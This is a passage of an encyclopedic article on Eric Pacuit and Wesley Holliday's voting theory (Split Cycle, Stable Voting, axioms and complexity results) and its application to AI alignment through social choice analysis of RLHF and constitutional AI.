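Split Cycle finds the victory with the smallest margin in each majority cycle (or victories, if several tie). After checking all the cycles, it discards these victories. The remaining victories count as defeats, and the undefeated candidates win. In this example, it discards A's victory over B. B still defeats C, and C still defeats A, so B wins. More precisely, x defeats y if x has a positive margin over y and, in every majority cycle that contains both, this margin is larger than the cycle's smallest margin. Someone is always undefeated, because a cycle of defeats would include its own smallest-margin victory, which the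 method has discarded.

Whichever candidate wins here, a majority would prefer another. Fifteen voters prefer C to A, 13 prefer B to C, and 12 prefer A to B. The majority against B is the smallest, and B would have been the Condorcet winner if one of those 12 voters had ranked B above A.

Minimax, a simpler method that picks the candidate whose worst loss is smallest, also elects B. But with more candidates, it can elect someone who loses to every other candidate. For example, if three candidates form a cycle with margins of at least 3 and each beats a fourth by 1, Minimax elects the fourth. Split Cycle does not, because the fourth candidate's losses are not part of any cycle.

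Split Cycle satisfies both independence of clones and immunity to spoilers. It also avoids a paradox that Fishburn and Brams described in 1983 and that Pacuit used in his 2012 course. In an instant runoff among 1,608 voters, B has 499 first places, H has 500 and W has 609, so B is eliminated and H wins. Suppose two more people vote, both honestly ranking B first and W last. H now has the fewest first places and is eliminated, so their votes cause W to win. Under Split Cycle, extra voters who rank a candidate last can never make that candidate a winner, and extra voters who rank a winner first can never make that winner lose.

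Split Cycle was not entirely new. After circulating their paper, Holliday and Pacuit learned that Jobst Heitzig, later one of their co-authors on the alignment paper, had defined an almost identical set of winners on a mailing list in 2004. Split Cycle also leaves ties more often than the related methods Beat Path and Ranked Pairs, which always choose from among the Split Cycle winners. Holliday and Pacuit argue that this extra decisiveness often has a drawback. In more than half of the cases in their seven-candidate simulations where Beat Path left fewer winners, adding a candidate had made a winner lose, even though that winner beat the new candidate one to one.

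### A weaker form of Arrow's condition

Suppose C withdraws from the 23-voter election. A then defeats B by 12 to 11, though A did not defeat B when C was running. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, so Split Cycle violates Arrow's IIA. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Holliday and Pacuit argue that this violation is justified because whether a margin is large enough for a defeat can depend on how incoherent the electorate's preferences are as a whole. In this election, C's presence creates a cycle.

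They replace IIA with a weaker condition, Coherent IIA. Suppose x defeats y in one election, and each voter ranks x and y in the same order in a second election as in the first. Then x must still defeat y in the second if the margins differ only because other candidates have left or because margins other than the one between x and y have shrunk or disappeared. These changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle, so removing C cannot cancel a defeat between A and B, although adding C may.

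The main theorem combines Coherent IIA with five better-known axioms. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and it must always leave someone undefeated. A defeat must still hold if every voter is duplicated. In a two-candidate race, extra support must not undo a candidate's victory. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings must change nothing. Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that satisfies all six axioms, meaning that any other such rule declares a defeat only where Split Cycle does. Split Cycle is not the only rule that satisfies them, since a rule under which no candidate ever defeats another also does. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022), Yifeng Ding, Holliday and Pacuit added two axioms that single it out.

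Weakening IIA is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem and its relatives. Arrow also required the group's verdicts to form a ranking, and Split Cycle's verdicts need not form one. In the 23-voter election, B defeats C and C defeats A, but B does not defeat A. Holliday and Pacuit argue that escaping these theorems requires giving up both IIA and the ranking requirement.

In another paper, published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2025, they extended Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. May showed that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that treats voters and candidates equally and responds positively to added support. Holliday and Pacuit added axioms for three candidates, including one against spoilers and one against the paradox of the two late voters. Any method that satisfies all the axioms must choose from the Minimax winners. If no two margins are equal, Minimax, Split Cycle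 and Stable Voting agree in three-candidate elections, so the theorem supports all three methods in those elections, and it supports choosing B in the 23-voter election.

Pacuit and Holliday also worked with Chase Norman to develop a framework for voting theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They used it to verify properties of Split Cycle.

### Stable Voting

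Split Cycle needs a tiebreaker when it leaves several candidates undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, build one out of a principle about newcomers: if x would win without y, and x beats y one to one, then x should still win when y runs. Two candidates may both have such a claim, so the authors allow a tiebreaker to choose between them. Their method works as follows:

1. If only one candidate is undefeated under Split Cycle, that candidate wins.
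2. Otherwise, list every pair (x, y) in which x is undefeated, in order from the largest margin of x over y to the smallest, including negative margins. The winner is the first x in the list who would win under Stable Voting after y's removal from all the ballots.

In the 23-voter election, the first step elects B. A variant, Simple Stable Voting, skips the test for defeat, goes through all the pairs, and reaches the same result more slowly.

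| Pair (x, y) | Margin of x over y | Winner without y | Does x win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 7 | B | no |
| B, C | 3 | A | no |
| A, B | 1 | C | no |
| B, A | −1 | B | yes |

An example with four candidates shows how the tiebreaker works. Suppose W beats X by 12 votes, X beats Y by 10, Z beats Y by 8, Y beats W by 6 and W beats Z by 4, while X and Z are within two votes of each other. Split Cycle leaves W and Z undefeated. The first pair to check is W and X. With X removed, the other three form a cycle in which Z has the smallest loss, so Z would win instead of W. The next pair is Z and Y. With Y removed, W beats both X and Z, so W would win instead of Z. The third pair is W and Z. With Z removed, the other three form a cycle in which W has the smallest loss, so W is elected.

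The simple version is easier to explain to voters, and the full version runs faster on a computer. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that, when no two margins are equal, the simple version always picks one of the Split Cycle winners. The two versions would then always agree, so an election could use the simple one to explain the rule and the full one to count the votes. In *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, a paper for AAAI 2026, Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture for up to six candidates and refuted it for more than six. They proved it by hand for up to five. For six, and to find a counterexample with seven, they used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be satisfied. The two versions can therefore disagree when there are more than six candidates, though such cases must be rare, because earlier random searches had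 found no counterexample.

Anyone can run a poll with Stable Voting at StableVoting.org. Pacuit and Holliday have also written pref_voting, a Python package for ranked voting. Pacuit's profile at AIM, the University of Maryland's AI institute, lists a paper on it in the *Journal of Open Source Software*. In 2024 Stairs reported that they were writing a book in defence of Stable Voting. Pacuit hopes the method would reduce polarisation, because a candidate who wants to beat every rival one to one has reason to appeal widely and to compromise. No government election has yet tested this prediction.

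### Objections and replies

Defenders of instant runoff such as Greg Dennis argue that it almost always elects the Condorcet winner, and that Condorcet methods need a backup rule that is harder to explain. A database of 149 American instant-runoff elections up to July 2021 supports the first point. Every election had a Condorcet winner, and that candidate lost only in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009. Holliday and Pacuit think the same record favors Condorcet methods, which would have settled all 149 elections by simply electing the Condorcet winner, without any rounds of elimination (though voters might have voted differently under another method). They prefer this to using a fairly complicated rule often, even if the rarely needed backup rule is complicated. They add that Minimax is a simple backup rule, and they first proposed Stable Voting for settings such as clubs and committees, where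 a sophisticated method may meet less resistance.

A backup rule also matters most in small groups. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) counted 205 elections without a Condorcet winner among 974 from StableVoting.org, which had about nine voters on average. In a collection of 458 large elections, only two lacked a Condorcet winner. Some of the 205 may lack one because of tied votes rather than cycles. Holliday has since proposed a simpler Condorcet method for public elections. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) analyses it for races with four or five finalists.

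Ding and colleagues also object that instant runoff is unfair. Suppose that 37 per cent of voters rank a Democrat first, a moderate Republican second and a hardline Republican third, and 3 per cent rank the Democrat first but the hardliner second. Another 32 per cent rank the hardliner first and the moderate second, and 28 per cent rank the moderate first and the hardliner second. The moderate is eliminated first and the hardliner wins. If 3 per cent of voters move from the hardliner's camp to ranking the moderate first, the moderate wins. If instead the 3 per cent who rank the Democrat first and the hardliner second move the moderate above the hardliner, the hardliner still wins. Their preference between the two Republicans counts for less because it is lower on the ballot. Ding and colleagues concede that this unequal treatment could be reasonable if one knew that voters' preference for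 their first choice over their second was stronger than their preference for their second over their third.

Under Stable Voting, as under instant runoff, ranking a winner higher can occasionally make that candidate lose. Pacuit's 2012 course includes an example of a runoff with 17 voters in which A wins, but loses to C after two voters move A from second place to first. This change eliminates B instead of C, and C then gets B's remaining votes. In simulations with six candidates and up to 51 voters, Holliday and Pacuit found that such failures were far rarer under Stable Voting than under instant runoff.

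Stable Voting winners can be hard to compute. Applying the definition to *n* candidates may require finding winners among many sets of *n* − 1, and so on down. In July 2026, *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou 2026) proved that finding a winner is PSPACE-complete for both versions, so a fast general algorithm probably doesn't exist for either. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast general algorithm for Stable Voting would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

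Their proof turns logical formulas into elections. Each variable in a formula becomes a pair of candidates, and removing one of the pair sets the variable to true or false. The order of the margins determines whether the formula must hold for some value of the variable or for both. One designated candidate wins exactly when the formula is true.

Dickey and colleagues put the practical limit at around 25 to 30 candidates. They also give a 15-candidate example in which, under the simple version, a candidate who beats ten of the others loses the election to one who beats only one, which would be hard to justify to the losing side. Holliday and Pacuit had partly answered the practical worry in 2021. They noted that few committees choose among more than 20 candidates, and that tied margins are unlikely in large electorates, so the count can ignore everyone outside the smallest group whose members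 all beat every outsider. They expect that group to contain only a few front runners.

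## From voting theory to AI alignment, 2023 to 2026

By autumn 2023 Pacuit, Holliday and Alexander Kristoffersen of Berkeley were using machine learning to study strategic voting. That April the University of Maryland had opened a Center for Values-Centered Artificial Intelligence with $700,000 in seed funding, according to the university's *Grand Challenges Grant Launches Values-Centered AI Initiative*. The centre brings together computer scientists, philosophers and researchers from several other fields, and the university's *Grand Challenges* page lists Pacuit among the centre's faculty. Participants in the centre's autumn seminar commented on the voting study.

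### Networks that learn to vote strategically

Like the 2004 paper on polls, *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) examines how much a voter must know about the other voters to benefit from an insincere ballot. It tests whether a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers to fit examples, can learn to cast such ballots.

Each network stood in for one voter on a committee of 5 to 21 people choosing among three to six candidates. Its input was a set of numbers for how much that voter valued each candidate, plus one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

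- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of those totals
- every majority margin
- the order of the margins by size
- only the winner of each head-to-head comparison
- only the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely

The network then chose one of the possible rankings (6 with three candidates, 720 with six). Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting methods. They measured the voter's average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between her favourite and least favourite candidates.

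Borda was highly manipulable, and fairly small networks learned to exploit it. Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, was also highly manipulable. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. The results depended partly on how the researchers generated the electorates. In two of their three statistical models, large enough networks that knew only who won each head-to-head comparison profited against all eight methods, though the gains varied widely. The third model places voters and candidates on a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates. In that model, even the best networks could not profit against Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

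Instant runoff resisted manipulation better than its theoretical record suggests. An ideal manipulator, with complete information and unlimited computing power, could exploit it more than some other methods, but networks with limited information mostly could not exploit it. The exception was a network that knew only the sincere winners, which achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain against instant runoff and almost none against Minimax or Split Cycle.

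Stable Voting, the method Holliday and Pacuit recommend, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10. With an even number of voters, two candidates can tie head-to-head. When that happens, Stable Voting leaves fewer tied elections than Minimax, so a single voter has more power over the result and manipulation is somewhat easier.

In all these elections, one voter strategizes while the others vote honestly. The networks are voters, not AI systems to be aligned. The Borda result still has some bearing on alignment, because a common way of training language models combines people's judgments much as Borda does.

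### The Berkeley workshop and the position paper

On 6–8 December 2023, Holliday, Heitzig and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer held a workshop at Berkeley called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. The workshop's website, SC4AI, lists 27 participants, including Pacuit. He gave a talk on voting methods, according to the University of Maryland's *Eric at Berkeley* (2023).

The workshop led to a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which appeared online in April and at the machine-learning conference ICML that summer. Nine of its twelve authors had attended the workshop. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, was among the three who had not. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate how much of the paper is Pacuit's.

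The paper focuses mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a language model's two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The standard way to fit the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

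*p* = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))),

which means that *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would be the same if all 100 people were torn between the answers and each chose A 60 per cent of the time. The method assumes that there is one correct reward, which people report with some error, so it treats the 40 as noise. A language model trained only to maximise this reward would always give answer A.

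Conitzer and colleagues object that when the comparisons come from different people, this procedure already aggregates their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They note, citing earlier work by Siththaranjan and others, that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. An answer gets one Borda point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. If people compare every pair equally often and each answer has its own reward, the answer with the most Borda points gets the highest reward. In the 23-voter election described earlier, which also appears in the paper, C would get the highest reward, whereas Split Cycle elects B.

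Borda also fails independence of clones, and a chatbot may well produce several answers that are nearly the same. Suppose developers add a third answer, B*, which is a copy of B with a small mistake that everyone notices. Sixty people now rank the answers A, B, B* and forty rank them B, B*, A. If they all compare every pair, B wins 140 comparisons, A wins 120 and B* wins 40. The fitted reward for B is now about 0.3 higher than the reward for A, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. (A neural network that scores similar answers similarly need not behave exactly like this.)

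Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a language model, guided by a written list of principles. The model being trained first revises its answers to fit principles drawn from the list. A second model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers train the reward model on its judgments. People no longer disagree over individual answers, but someone has to decide who writes the principles and how to settle disputes about them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. The answers would be ranked according to each principle, and a voting method would combine the rankings. People could choose the principles in an earlier vote.

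### Questions and proposals

An election normally starts with a list of candidates, but in alignment it is unclear what the candidates are. They could be all possible settings of a model's parameters, though nobody could compare these in practice. They could also be the answers to a single prompt, or probability distributions over those answers. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for distributions on controversial questions, because a model that always gives the same answer will always leave out the same considerations. A voting rule that picks several winners could instead select three representative answers for the model to list.

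Who should vote is also an open question. AI developers and researchers have recruited people through online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to judge answers. The paper suggests drawing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to others. It also suggests that the form of feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. Comments in a text box are natural and informative, but according to the paper, training methods at the time could not use them.

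They sketch four procedures for combining the feedback. The first uses real people's rankings. The other three use a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and apply it to a simulated population that resembles the real one.

| Who votes | What the voting rule produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A jury of real people for each prompt | A collective ranking of the answers | Developers fit the reward model to it |
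| Simulated people | A collective rating of each answer | The rating serves as the reward |
| Simulated people | A winning answer | The language model learns to imitate it |
| Simulated people, each time someone uses the system | A winner among many candidate answers | The user receives it |

The paper does not test any of these procedures. Those that use simulated voters depend on accurate predictions, and there is evidence that these can fail for the people aggregation already serves worst. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites studies in which models systematically mispredicted minorities' preferences even when they predicted the majority's well.

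Real voters may vote strategically. Suppose people rate an answer from 0 to 10 and developers take the average. One person thinks the answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what that person wants. If developers take the median instead, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategy-proof here if people care only about how close the result is to their honest rating.

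Here, as elsewhere, the authors draw on Pacuit's earlier work. They cite his 2019 paper with Holliday on uncertainty about the voting method, but add that developers often cannot guarantee this uncertainty, just as they cannot rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure. They also refer readers to his encyclopedia entry and the pref_voting package for the range of voting methods, and to his 2020 paper with Holliday on Arrow's theorem. They do not argue for Split Cycle, Stable Voting or any other method.

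They also doubt that people's answers always express settled preferences. Someone who has to make a moral choice, such as which patient should receive a kidney, may become indecisive. Developers could try to correct for this, but they might discard real information, and someone could abuse the correction to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Arrow, Sen and the case for personal models

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model with everyone while treating everyone equally. Conitzer and colleagues cite this paper but see Arrow's theorem as a reason to weaken its conditions. Many non-dictatorial methods remain if the collective ranking of two answers may depend partly on how people rank other answers. Holliday and Pacuit had already weakened Arrow's independence condition in this way for elections.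 The drawback in alignment is that the result can then depend on which answers the developers decide to compare, which makes protection against clones more important.

This reply does not apply to Mishra's other argument, because that argument uses a theorem of Amartya Sen's that does not require independence. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over some private matter. His example concerns a prude, a lewd person and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, the lewd person reads it and the prude does not. Yet both would prefer the prude to read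 it instead.

(Mishra's own example, in which two people rank statements about whether a political party is fascist, does not produce this conflict. The judgments it appeals to all fit one consistent ranking.)

Mishra infers that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that developers should align models narrowly with particular groups of users. Separate models are still subject to Sen's theorem, though. They protect each person's private choice by giving up the outcome that both people prefer. Developers must choose between these two attractive principles, and in many cases letting people decide for themselves may be the right choice.

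Gârbacea makes a more practical case for personal models. If 60 per cent of people like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a model trained on everyone's preferences will be direct and serve the 40 per cent badly. This conflict is avoidable, because a model can answer each user in the style that user prefers. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than others on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. This supports adapting a model's style, but does little to settle disputes over what a model should refuse to do. Gârbacea accepts that factual accuracy, safety and the treatment of content that harms other people must be the same for every user, and proposes setting those limits through transparent deliberation that people can contest, so a group must still make a collective decision.

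Some decisions, such as which patient receives a kidney, cannot be personalised. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that when a system's decisions affect several people, learning what each of them wants does not settle how to combine their preferences. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. A list of numbers, one for each feature, then summarises the system's effect on people's welfare, and each person's gain is the sum of those numbers multiplied by that person's weights. Finding the system with the greatest total welfare becomes a standard optimisation problem, to which designers can add limits on the harm to any person or group. They also show that people have no reason to misreport their preferences if the system adopts those of one person drawn at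 random. How far the results carry over to real systems depends on how well weighted sums describe people's preferences.

The position paper had already allowed for more than one model. It compares the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where people who disagree strongly may do better to split up. But it warns that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. The two sides are closer on this point than the title of Gârbacea's paper suggests. They agree that some behaviour should vary between users and some should not, but who should decide which behaviour varies is still an open question.

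In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. Strategy-proof rules do not protect against this, because people whose values have shifted may report them honestly.

RLHF has changed less since 2024 than one might expect. Conitzer and colleagues called it the leading companies' primary strategy for making language models more capable and controllable, and in August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues still described it as the standard approach to alignment. Developers now also train models extensively on mathematics and programming tasks, which involve no conflicting preferences to combine. A program can check the answers to these tasks, but not to questions on which people's values differ.

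### After the position paper

Pacuit then taught his course on social choice and machine learning in Leuven in the summer of 2024. The second workshop in the series was in Santiago de Compostela that October, and Heitzig (2024), in *Save the date 19+20 October*, reported about 40 registered participants. Conitzer, Heitzig and Holliday organised it without Pacuit. He joined them in organising the third, and his name is on the invitation Holliday (2024) sent in December, *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*. They held it in Detroit on 19 May 2025, at a conference on autonomous agents. According to SC4AI, the workshop's topics included learning from collective feedback, constitutional AI, and software for collecting preferences and making collective choices.

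According to SC4AI, the original three organised the Paris workshop of February 2026, again without Pacuit. The *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)* does not list him as a speaker either. One talk was about applying social choice while a language model is in use, as the last procedure in the table above does. Holliday and Heitzig have since joined a team, funded by the British research agency ARIA, that is developing ways to combine people's views on which risks from AI are acceptable. Pacuit is not listed as a member.

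Pacuit does not seem to have explained publicly why he took up AI alignment. The profile Stairs wrote in July 2024, the month of the ICML conference, is entirely about elections. Maryland's AI institute, AIM, lists him as faculty, but the papers on his page there are all about voting. The 2026 paper at the top of his PhilPeople list, *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, is also about voting.
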